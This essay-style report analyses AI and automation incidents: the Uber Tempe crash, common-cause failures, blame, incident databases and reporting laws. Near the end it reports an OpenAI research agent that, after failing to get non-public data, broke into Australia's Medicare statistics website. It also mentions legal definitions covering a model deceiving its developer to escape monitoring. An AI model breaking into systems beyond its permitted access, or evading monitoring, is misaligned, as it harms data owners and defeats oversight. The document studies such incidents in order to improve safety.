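In Tempe, several such models were wrong at once. The software's rules did not account for jaywalkers. The operator behaved as if the car could drive safely without her. The engineers who limited the emergency braking assumed she would be watching. Better feedback to the operator and her supervisors could have corrected these assumptions.

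Dobbe's example from outside transport is a Dutch scandal over childcare benefits, in which the authorities used a risk-classification system and wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. Many fell deep into debt, and some lost their homes. He argues that the designers' model of the process should have included how a false accusation affects a family, which would have led them to require a proper way to appeal.

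A developer who follows Leveson should write down the states that the system must never enter, such as approaching an unidentified object too fast to stop. Someone must be responsible for preventing each state and have a way to detect it. The checks must continue after launch because, as Dobbe explains, organisations under pressure to cut costs tend to drift towards greater risk.

Leveson's account explains more of the Tempe crash than the other two do, because it covers the software, the operator and the managers in the same terms. But this breadth makes the theory hard to prove wrong, because an analyst can find a limit that nobody enforced after almost any accident. It is more useful as a list of questions to ask before an accident.

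### One fault behind several failures

All three accounts imply that a developer should ask whether its layers of protection can fail for the same reason. A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this matters.

Suppose a system has three layers, each of which misses 1 dangerous case in 100. If the layers fail independently, the chance that all three miss the same case is:

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001, or 1 in a million

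Now suppose that a single fault disables all three layers in 1 case in 1,000. The chance that a case gets through becomes:

0.001 + 0.999 × 0.000001 ≈ 0.001, or 1 in 1,000

The risk is about a thousand times larger, and almost all of it comes from the shared fault. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Improving the layers then has almost no effect:

| Design | Cases that get through if the layers are independent | Cases that get through with the shared fault |
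|---|---|---|
| Three layers, each missing 1 in 100 | 1 in 1 million | About 1 in 1,000 |
| A fourth layer, equally good | 1 in 100 million | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Three layers, each ten times better | 1 in 1 billion | About 1 in 1,000 |
| The original three layers, with the shared fault half as common | 1 in 1 million | About 1 in 2,000 |

At Three Mile Island, every safety system had at least one backup, but the closed valves made the backup pumps useless.

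Weak safety culture usually makes every layer somewhat worse rather than disabling them all at once, but this can be just as dangerous. If each of the three layers misses 1 case in 10 instead of 1 in 100, then 1 case in 1,000 gets through all three instead of 1 in a million, the same thousandfold increase. The decline is hard to notice because an inspector who tests any one layer will find that it still catches 90 per cent of dangerous cases.

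Culture can affect every layer because the same managers decide how the software brakes, how many people sit in the car and who checks on them. Drawing on press reports, Macrae describes how this may have happened at Uber. The company hoped to launch a driverless taxi service by the end of 2018. In November 2017 it reportedly set a target of no more than one "bad experience" per ride, and a few days later engineers disabled emergency braking to reduce sudden stops. The company also wanted its cars to cover more miles, which reportedly encouraged it to cut the crew from two people to one. If these reports are right, pressure to launch weakened both the software's braking and the human check on it.

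The evidence for these links is weaker than the evidence for the decisions. It comes largely from insiders who spoke to journalists, and the NTSB did not explore it. Uber's practical reasons for both changes may also be true, since a company in a hurry will readily accept a practical argument for removing a safeguard.

### Macrae's five sources of risk

Macrae tried to classify everything that went wrong in Tempe. He analysed 48 reports, of which 18 came from the federal investigation, seven from Uber and 23 from the press. He labelled each contributing factor, grouped similar ones into 24 patterns, and sorted the patterns into five sources of risk.

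| Source of risk | What it covers | A finding from Tempe |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | How the parts depend on one another | Wrong labels led to wrong predictions, which prevented early braking |
| Organisational | Staffing, supervision and outside oversight | Neither the state nor the federal government checked whether Uber's tests were safe |
| Technological | What the technology can and can't do | In the three weeks before the crash, people reportedly had to take over every one to three miles |
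| Epistemic | What people know and how they learn | Near misses, including a car driving on the sidewalk, reportedly went unreviewed for days |
| Cultural | Shared values and beliefs | Leaders reportedly focused on miles driven, which says little about whether the software is improving |

The NTSB documents a lack of outside oversight. Developers could choose whether to send the federal road-safety regulator a report on their own safety, and the regulator did not evaluate the reports. By the end of 2019, only 16 developers had submitted one, while 62 held permits to test automated vehicles in California alone.

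The epistemic category is the most useful addition to the usual list of causes because a company with good intentions and good engineers may still encounter surprises faster than it can study them. Macrae concludes that a developer should run no more tests than it can learn from. The Uber manager who warned executives before the crash had made a similar point: "do not drive the cars more than is necessary".

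Macrae calls the framework provisional because it comes from a single crash. Its categories overlap. For example, the decision to leave one operator alone could count as organisational or cultural. With 24 patterns to choose from, an investigator will find a few in almost any company. The framework is therefore a good checklist, but it does not show which patterns cause the most harm.

Macrae also suggests that the framework could explain failures in medicine. A model built to help decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital rated those who also had asthma as lower risk. The patients with asthma had done better than others, but only because the hospital always sent them straight to intensive care. The data didn't show how dangerous their condition was without that treatment, so a hospital that followed the model might have withheld it.

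*Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems* (Macrae, 2024) extended the framework to healthcare through 40 interviews with people who develop, manage or regulate medical AI. It added sources of resilience, the practices that may counter each kind of risk. Accident reports reveal little about these practices because the reports cover failures that nobody caught in time. Interviews can suggest which practices to study, but they can't measure how much harm those practices prevent.

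### What technical terms leave out

Much AI safety research describes failures in technical terms. Raji and Dobbe tested those terms against real cases, starting from a well-known list of problems that Dario Amodei and colleagues published in 2016.

Uber could supervise the operator in the Tempe crash through a camera in the car, but managers rarely used it. The crash therefore differs from what technical researchers call "absent supervision", though it looks similar because the operator was not in a position to intervene.

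Joshua Brown's fatal Tesla crash in 2016 seems to involve "safe interruptibility", the ability of a person to stop a system safely. Brown could have stopped the car at any moment by braking, but he was not ready to. The safety feature worked, but he did not use it as the designers had assumed. A developer who checked only that the feature existed would have missed this problem.

Raji and Dobbe conclude that investigators rarely attribute such failures to a technical malfunction. This is true of the official findings, but it can make the technology seem less important than it was. For example, discarding an object's history whenever its label changed was a technical mistake with a technical fix. Engineers need the technical terms to make such repairs, but they also need to know how people will behave around the machine.

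### What the courts decided

Uber settled with Herzberg's family, according to Fortune (2019). Local prosecutors in Maricopa County had worked with Uber before, so they passed the question of criminal charges to Sheila Polk, the attorney for Yavapai County. In a letter of 4 March 2019, Polk (2019) wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for the company, but did not explain why. She returned the case to Maricopa County and recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen.

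Prosecutors later charged the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide, which carried at least a year in prison, according to ABC15's *Backup driver in self-driving Uber that killed woman pleads guilty*. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023) reports that her lawyers said at the hearing she had been reading work messages on a company phone on her knee while the television show played on her own phone, on the passenger seat. That differs from her first account, that she was using Uber's tablet, and from the NTSB's finding that she had put her own phone at the bottom of the centre console. Because she pleaded guilty, no jury had to decide between these accounts.

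One of her lawyers also argued that Uber shared the blame because it had put her in the car without a second employee, and said "It was not a question of if but when". No court divided the blame between her and Uber. A civil jury can do that, as one did for Tesla and the driver in the Key Largo case, but Uber's settlement with the family made such a verdict unlikely.

### The nearest human

Elish thinks people like Vasquez serve as a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. This can happen even when the operator had little control over what the system did.

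After Three Mile Island, a front-page headline in the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident "primarily on human error", although the control room had misled the operators. Elish finds a similar pattern in coverage of Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board.

Ice had blocked the plane's speed sensors, so the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them pulled the nose up, and the plane stalled. At very steep angles the computer treated its readings as invalid, so the stall warning stopped. When a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again, as if he had made things worse. Airbus knew the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but had not yet replaced the ones on this plane. News reports concentrated on the pilots.

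The Tempe police chief told a reporter early on that Uber was probably not at fault and raised the possibility of seeking charges against the backup driver. Elish says in MIT Technology Review's *When algorithms mess up, the nearest human gets the blame* (2019) that people should ask who bears the risk of technology companies' experiments.

Operators do not always get the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave six patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. Elish points out that investigators had already spent months looking for the cause before the public heard about the overdoses, and that the technicians had no way to see the fault. Her theory predicts that operators get the most blame when the news breaks quickly and they seem to have been in control. Elish's few cases can't show how common this pattern is, but a researcher could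 test the prediction by comparing coverage of many accidents.

The idea only partly fits Vasquez. She did not design the software or decide to work alone, and nothing warned her that the car was suppressing braking. But she could have braked at any time, and she was not watching the road, whereas the operators at Three Mile Island were trying to do their jobs with misleading instruments.

### Was the operator the probable cause?

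In *Death By Uber 4*, Green accepts most of the NTSB's analysis but calls its conclusion "astonishing". The agency agreed that people are very poor at watching reliable automation, yet it named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's failings only as contributing factors.

Green thinks this follows a convention in transport safety, in which investigators treat the event closest to the crash as its cause. This tends to put the blame on whoever had the last chance to act. Uber had months and large resources to prevent the crash, while Vasquez had a few seconds. He adds that Uber chose to test on an SUV, and cites studies estimating that SUVs are 50 to 340 per cent more likely than ordinary cars to kill a pedestrian they hit.

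He is right that the NTSB's reasoning does not single her out. The agency found that an attentive operator would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. But Volvo's own brakes or better prediction software could have prevented it too. When any one of several changes would have been enough, the absence of one is not the main cause just because that change would have worked.

Green's claim that Vasquez's inattention was inevitable is weaker. He argues that she had learned to trust the car over 73 uneventful circuits and that the software should have told her when to take over. But Uber's operators were supposed to watch the road constantly, not wait for a warning, and her training had covered jaywalkers. The software may not have been very reliable either. If people had to take over every one to three miles, an operator would have intervened about four to 11 times on each 11-mile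 loop. That rate may include trivial interventions or other routes, and on the night of the crash the car had driven itself for 19 minutes. Still, the rate makes it harder to argue that Vasquez had no reason to expect a failure.

The simplest reply to Green and Elish is that Vasquez knowingly broke a clear rule. Uber banned phones in the driver's seat, and the prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez had "one job and one job only". Anyone's mind can wander on a dull drive, but she chose to start a television show before setting off.

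Vasquez's choice does not excuse Uber. The company had already caught other operators breaking the same rule, and it had put the phone ban in a larger policy booklet instead of having each operator sign it. A manager who knows that some operators use their phones has to plan for it, just as an engineer has to plan for jaywalkers. Uber was to blame for relying on Vasquez without checking, though that does not lessen her blame for what she did.

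Ryan Conmy, Porter and Habli (2023), in *Safety engineering, role responsibility and lessons from the Uber ATG Tempe Accident*, separate several kinds of responsibility that arguments about blame tend to mix up. Role responsibility consists of the duties that come with a job. Causal responsibility means having helped to cause something. Legal responsibility can lead to compensation or punishment, and moral responsibility means deserving blame or praise. People can help to cause an accident without deserving blame, as when the curators of a collection of road-sign photographs never expected anyone to use it in a car.

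Vasquez was responsible in all four ways. Uber failed in its duties, helped to cause the crash and paid a settlement, but faced no criminal charge. Blame is hardest to assign to its individual managers and engineers, because so many people shaped the outcome. Philosophers call this difficulty the problem of many hands. Ryan Conmy and colleagues propose that developers record in advance which role must control each risk. At Uber, such a record might have shown that nobody was responsible for the combined effect of weaker braking and a lone operator.

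Leveson calls blame "the enemy of safety", because people who fear punishment hide their mistakes. Aviation deals with this by keeping safety reports separate from decisions about liability. Dobbe recommends a "just culture", in which an organisation agrees in advance on a fair way to judge risky acts. The organisation need not forgive everything, but staff can report honest mistakes without fear.

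The NTSB directed its remedies at organisations, whatever its verdict implied about the operator. It asked Uber to finish building its safety management system and the federal regulator to require safety reports from developers and evaluate those reports. Another developer has since acquired Uber's self-driving division, according to the NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*. The recommendation to the regulator could therefore protect more people, because it would apply to every company that tests automated cars on public roads.

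## What incident records show and what they miss

The NTSB could explain the Tempe crash because it had the car's logs, Uber's internal records and 20 months to study them. Few AI incidents get an investigation like that, so researchers who want to know how often each cause occurs must usually work from news reports.

*The Self-Driving Uber That Killed a Pedestrian in 2018* (Beene and Levin, 2019) reports that the NTSB released more than 400 pages on the Tempe crash in one day. By contrast, the AI Incident Database's entry for the crash, *Incident 4*, is based on 25 news reports, 22 of them from 2018, the year before the NTSB published its conclusions. The earliest report places Elaine Herzberg at a crosswalk, although she was crossing well away from one. A program labelled the case "lack of capability or robustness" and gave the AI as the main cause. None of the labels on the page mentions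 the operator or Uber's management.

### Coding an incident from news reports

*A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents*, by Pittaras and McGregor, describes a way to infer the technical causes of incidents from news reports. An annotator labels the system's goal, the methods it used and the causes of its failure. News reports nearly always reveal the goal but often leave out the method and rarely establish the cause, so the annotator starts with the goal and works towards the cause.

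Their worked example is incident 72. A Palestinian man posted "good morning" in Arabic on Facebook, whose software translated it into Hebrew as "attack them". Israeli police arrested him. The coding goes as follows:

1. The news reports describe a translation, so the annotator labels the goal "Translation".
2. The annotator looks up earlier incidents with the same goal. In one, Google Translate paired "he" with "hardworking" and "she" with "lazy".
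3. One report mentions that Facebook had switched to neural networks for translation. From this and from what specialists know about such systems, the annotator chooses the methods "Neural Network" and "Distributional Learning", which means learning what a word means from the words around it.
4. Another passage explains that Arabic has many dialects, which makes it hard to translate. The annotator combines this with the known weaknesses of translation models and chooses the causes "Limited Training Data" and "Distributional Bias", a skew in the examples the model learned from.

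The annotator links each label to the passage that supports it and marks it "known" or "potential". Pittaras and McGregor had coded 41 incidents this way, about 12 per cent of the database at the time, and just over half of the labels were "potential". A table of causes drawn from these labels would mix facts with informed guesses.

Looking up similar incidents can also lead annotators to repeat earlier guesses. If they guess that limited data caused one translation failure, they are more likely to give the next one the same label, even though nobody has learned anything new about either system.

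The scheme covers only technical causes, so it has no label for the police decision to arrest a man over a machine translation. That decision was probably the easiest step to prevent. Pittaras and McGregor plan to add the views of other specialists, including human factors experts.

### Why nobody knows how common each cause is

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) reviewed how databases, companies and regulators define, detect and report AI incidents. It found disagreement over whether near misses count as incidents, and no widely adopted system for collecting them, although older high-risk industries do so routinely.

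People who agree on the definition of an incident may still count incidents differently. The AI Incident Database has a single entry for a collection of Tesla Autopilot crashes. Austin's schools documented 19 illegal passes of school buses, which a researcher could count as 19 incidents or as one software fault. The choice can change which cause looks most common, and Sidhu and colleagues list how to count among the unsolved problems.

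News coverage distorts the totals further. The OECD's incident monitor, which works from news articles, includes the death of a San Francisco cat named KitKat under a Waymo taxi (OECD's *Waymo Autonomous Vehicles Involved in Animal Deaths and Safety Concerns* (2025)). The cat was well known locally, and someone had filmed its death. The monitor would probably miss a tumour that both a program and a radiologist overlooked, because no news article would report it.

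Suppose that in one year AI contributes to 1,000 missed diagnoses and 100 car crashes, and that journalists report 1 per cent of the missed diagnoses and 90 per cent of the crashes. A database built from those reports would contain 10 missed diagnoses and 90 crashes. Crashes would look nine times as common as missed diagnoses when they were actually a tenth as common.

Kasneci and Kasneci argue that many of the most serious failures are like the missed tumour. The output looks plausible, the fault is spread over several components and people, and the harm builds up slowly, so an organisation comes to treat the failure as normal before anyone recognises it as a hazard. They don't estimate how common such failures are, and incident databases can't be used to work it out.

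These databases are still useful for questions that don't depend on frequency. One well-documented case is enough to show that a failure can happen, and a developer can check a new design against hundreds of old failures in an afternoon.

### A study of 1,331 incidents involving children

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent attempt to count causes. It covers 1,331 publicly reported incidents in which AI harmed someone under 18 or could plausibly have done so, 1,143 of them from the OECD's monitor. Two team members coded each incident independently, settled their disagreements by discussion, and assigned it one main type of failure.

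| Type of failure | Incidents | Share | Most common kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment: people, organisations and context | 779 | 59% | Use that breaks the norms of its setting (398), breaches of rules (227), overreliance or misleadingly humanlike design (146) |
| Misuse | 297 | 22% | Malicious use (228) |
| Technical failure of the model | 196 | 15% | Poor reliability (128), invented content (47) |
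| Privacy and data handling | 59 | 4% | Leaks of private information |

Malicious use is a security problem rather than a safety problem. Without the 228 cases of malicious use, deployment failures account for 71 per cent of incidents and technical failures for 18 per cent. This fits the view that the organisations and people around a model usually matter more than the model's errors.

The coders' agreement on failure types, measured on 150 incidents, was 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement. Researchers usually want at least 0.8 before drawing firm conclusions, so Jiao and colleagues call these results provisional. The coders disagreed most about whether a case broke a norm or a rule, and whether misuse was malicious or merely improper. Each of these pairs falls within a single row of the table, so the row totals are probably more reliable than the figures in the last column.

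Recording only one failure per incident, the one closest to the harm, is a bigger problem. A weapons detector at a high school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed him. Jiao and colleagues coded this as a reliability failure of the model, but they also write that the model's error was ordinary and became serious because the escalation procedure didn't require anyone to confirm the alarm before armed officers responded. Under the same rule, the Tempe crash would probably be coded as a failure of the software or the operator, and the statistics would not include Uber's safety culture.

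The results also don't apply to AI in cars or hospitals. A third of the incidents involved the sexualisation or sexual exploitation of children, often through fake images, and only 85 were coded mainly as physical harm to a child. A similar study of medical AI could give a very different distribution.

### Who must report, and how soon

Mandatory reports can reveal cases that no journalist has heard about. The main duties differ in who must report and what they leave out.

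| Duty | Who reports | Deadline | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| US crash reports | Makers and operators of automated cars, and makers of cars with driver assistance | Five days for serious crashes, monthly for minor crashes of automated cars | Dangerous driving without a crash, miles driven, details a company claims are confidential |
| US medical device reports | Manufacturers and hospitals | Usually 30 days for manufacturers and ten working days for hospitals | Errors nobody noticed, how often doctors used the device, often whether AI was at fault |
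| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | 15 days, or ten after a death and two after serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Near misses |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most capable models | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Most failures that injured nobody |

A US federal order first issued in 2021 requires robotaxi companies to report crashes. When a Cruise robotaxi dragged a woman in 2023, the company had to file its first report within one day. The regulator extended that deadline to five days in June 2025. A company doesn't have to file a crash report when its robotaxi illegally passes a school bus without hitting anything, which is one reason the regulator first learned from the news that Waymo's robotaxis were doing this.

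A medical device manufacturer must report within five working days when it has to act urgently to prevent further serious harm. Doctors may report problems but don't have to. The reporting system works best for visible injuries, such as a punctured artery. When a program misses a disease, the eventual diagnosis just looks late, and nobody may suspect the software. Few of the reports Reuters counted for devices containing AI mentioned a software problem.

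Article 73 of the EU's AI Act was due to apply from 2 August 2026. But in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules that Article 73 depends on, until as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for AI inside products such as medical devices. The deadlines in the table would not yet apply to systems covered by such a delay. Since August 2025, makers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay.

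Sidhu and colleagues point out that the Act's definition of a serious incident requires actual harm. California's definition, which New York has adopted, is slightly wider. It also covers cases where a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, if the deception materially increases the risk of a catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

A wider reporting duty would produce more reports of near misses to learn from, but also more paperwork for companies and regulators. On the Commission's draft form for high-risk systems, companies first report what went wrong and the likely cause, then give the root cause in a final report. The OECD's proposed form covers causes in detail from the start, with options such as overreliance and human error. The Commission's approach seems better for urgent reports, because a company that must name a cause within days will often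 guess, and may then defend its guess.

### What the NTSB asked for after Tempe

All these duties begin after something has gone wrong. The NTSB (2019) wanted regulators to examine a company's safeguards before its cars reached public roads. In December 2019, it sent out six recommendations:

- It asked the federal road-safety regulator to require a safety self-assessment from anyone testing automated cars on public roads, and to evaluate these assessments continually, including how each company keeps its operators attentive. These were two separate recommendations.
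- It asked Arizona to make developers apply for permission to test, with a plan for managing crashes and inattentive operators, and to have a group of experts judge each plan before granting a permit. These were also two recommendations.
- It asked the association of American motor vehicle administrators to tell the other states about the crash and encourage them to do the same.
- It asked Uber to finish its safety management system.

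The NTSB can't compel anyone to follow its advice, and its letters only request a reply within 90 days. The federal regulator's 2021 order requires reports of crashes that have already happened. In January 2025 the regulator proposed a voluntary national programme to review the safety of automated cars. Neither measure is the mandatory self-assessment the NTSB had asked for. The recommendation to Uber mattered much less after another developer acquired the company's self-driving division.

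A mandatory self-assessment might have helped in Tempe, because Uber had no formal safety plan at the time and would have had to describe how it monitored its operators. But a company can write a good plan and ignore it, as Cruise did on the night of its crash. The recommendation to evaluate the assessments was therefore at least as important as the one to require them. An evaluator who asked Uber how many hours of operator video its supervisors had watched would have learned more from the answer than from any written policy.

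### What late reporting cost in Australia

On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages released in parliament. Someone had asked the agent, an internal one that lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, to research medical spending. After trying and failing to get non-public data from another health agency, it hacked into the Medicare statistics website and retrieved public and non-public data.

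| Stage | Time taken |
|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record of it | Up to 54 days |
| From that record to OpenAI's email to Services Australia, which runs Medicare | At least 29 days |
| From the email until the prime minister's office and national security officials knew | 9 days |

OpenAI sent its email to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, and nobody at Services Australia looked at it for almost 36 hours. So a reporting duty also requires an inbox that someone monitors at all hours.

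For the 83 days before that email, the portal had a flaw the government did not know about. According to OpenAI's message, the flaw let the company's model make the server carry out instructions without a private account or password. A criminal who found the same flaw could have used it. Services Australia was working on repairs within four days of the email, so it would probably have fixed the flaw much sooner if it had been warned earlier.

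The known damage was small. OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had accessed patients' records or personal information, and Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, called the direct implications minor. The main problem with the delay was the avoidable risk. Other developers also missed the chance, for most of a summer, to check whether their own agents would respond to a refusal by breaking in elsewhere.

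A strict reporting deadline would have removed only part of the delay. If OpenAI had been required to report within 15 days of recording the breach, its email would have arrived about two weeks earlier, still up to 69 days after the event. The longest delay came before OpenAI recorded the breach, because it found the breach only when it reviewed billions of past agent runs. In July, iTnews' *Weekly Security Wrap* (2026) carried a report, based on unnamed sources, that OpenAI had taken a week to notice another of its agents hacking a company. Companies that run such agents should be required to look for incidents as well as report them.

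Automated monitoring alone won't find every incident. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of incidents.

The existing laws also probably would not have required a report. The breach injured nobody and did not seriously disrupt the health system, so it probably falls outside the EU's definition of a serious incident. It would meet California's definition only if the agent had also deceived OpenAI in a way that made a catastrophe materially more likely.

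The Australian government plans an AI safety regulator that could impose large penalties on companies that fail to report cybersecurity incidents "rapidly" or refuse independent checks of their models, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The review behind the plan recommends that officials consider reporting deadlines for misaligned behaviour as well as for hacking by agents. Such deadlines would cover some near misses, but it sets no rule and no start date, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026).

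### Should independent investigators see the logs?

Reports from companies are limited by what the company chooses to include. Cruise left the dragging out of two written reports to the federal regulator. In the Medicare case, the statement that the agent took no personal information came from OpenAI's own review. An outside investigator with access to the logs could check such claims and examine management decisions that a company has little reason to disclose.

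The most practical objection is that investigations take too many resources. The NTSB needed 20 months for one crash, and no agency could do that for every case in a database. Qualified people are also scarce. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, responded to the government's plan by asking, "Where are those people in the plan?" Investigators would have to focus on deaths, serious injuries and new kinds of failure.

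Companies also worry about sharing logs, with some reason, because logs can reveal how a product works and chatbot logs contain users' private conversations. Removing names may not protect users, since researchers have repeatedly recovered sensitive information from supposedly anonymous data. But investigators can read logs in confidence and publish only their findings. The NTSB, for example, published a second-by-second account of what Uber's software did without releasing the software.

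Legal exposure is harder to deal with, because a company may fear that an investigator's findings will be used against it in a lawsuit. American law keeps the NTSB's conclusions about probable cause out of suits for damages, though lawyers can still use the underlying facts. Australia's review suggested a new crime of failing to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by an AI model. Such a law could encourage better safeguards, but it could also discourage companies from searching their old logs, as OpenAI did when it found the Medicare breach. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by punishing concealment much more severely than an incident that a company finds and reports promptly.

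Investigators also depend on logs being kept. Sidhu and colleagues warn that the memory systems of current AI agents may not let anyone trace what happened, so a duty to preserve records has to come first. The records should cover the organisation as well as the software, including who approved each change and which safeguards were in place.

The most serious incidents are still worth investigating, but these objections are reasons to design the investigations carefully. There is also a good case for investigating some ordinary incidents. If investigators briefly examined 200 randomly chosen reports, with access to the logs, they could estimate the share involving each cause to within about seven percentage points. The estimate would still leave out unreported incidents, but it would no longer depend on which causes journalists happened to hear about.
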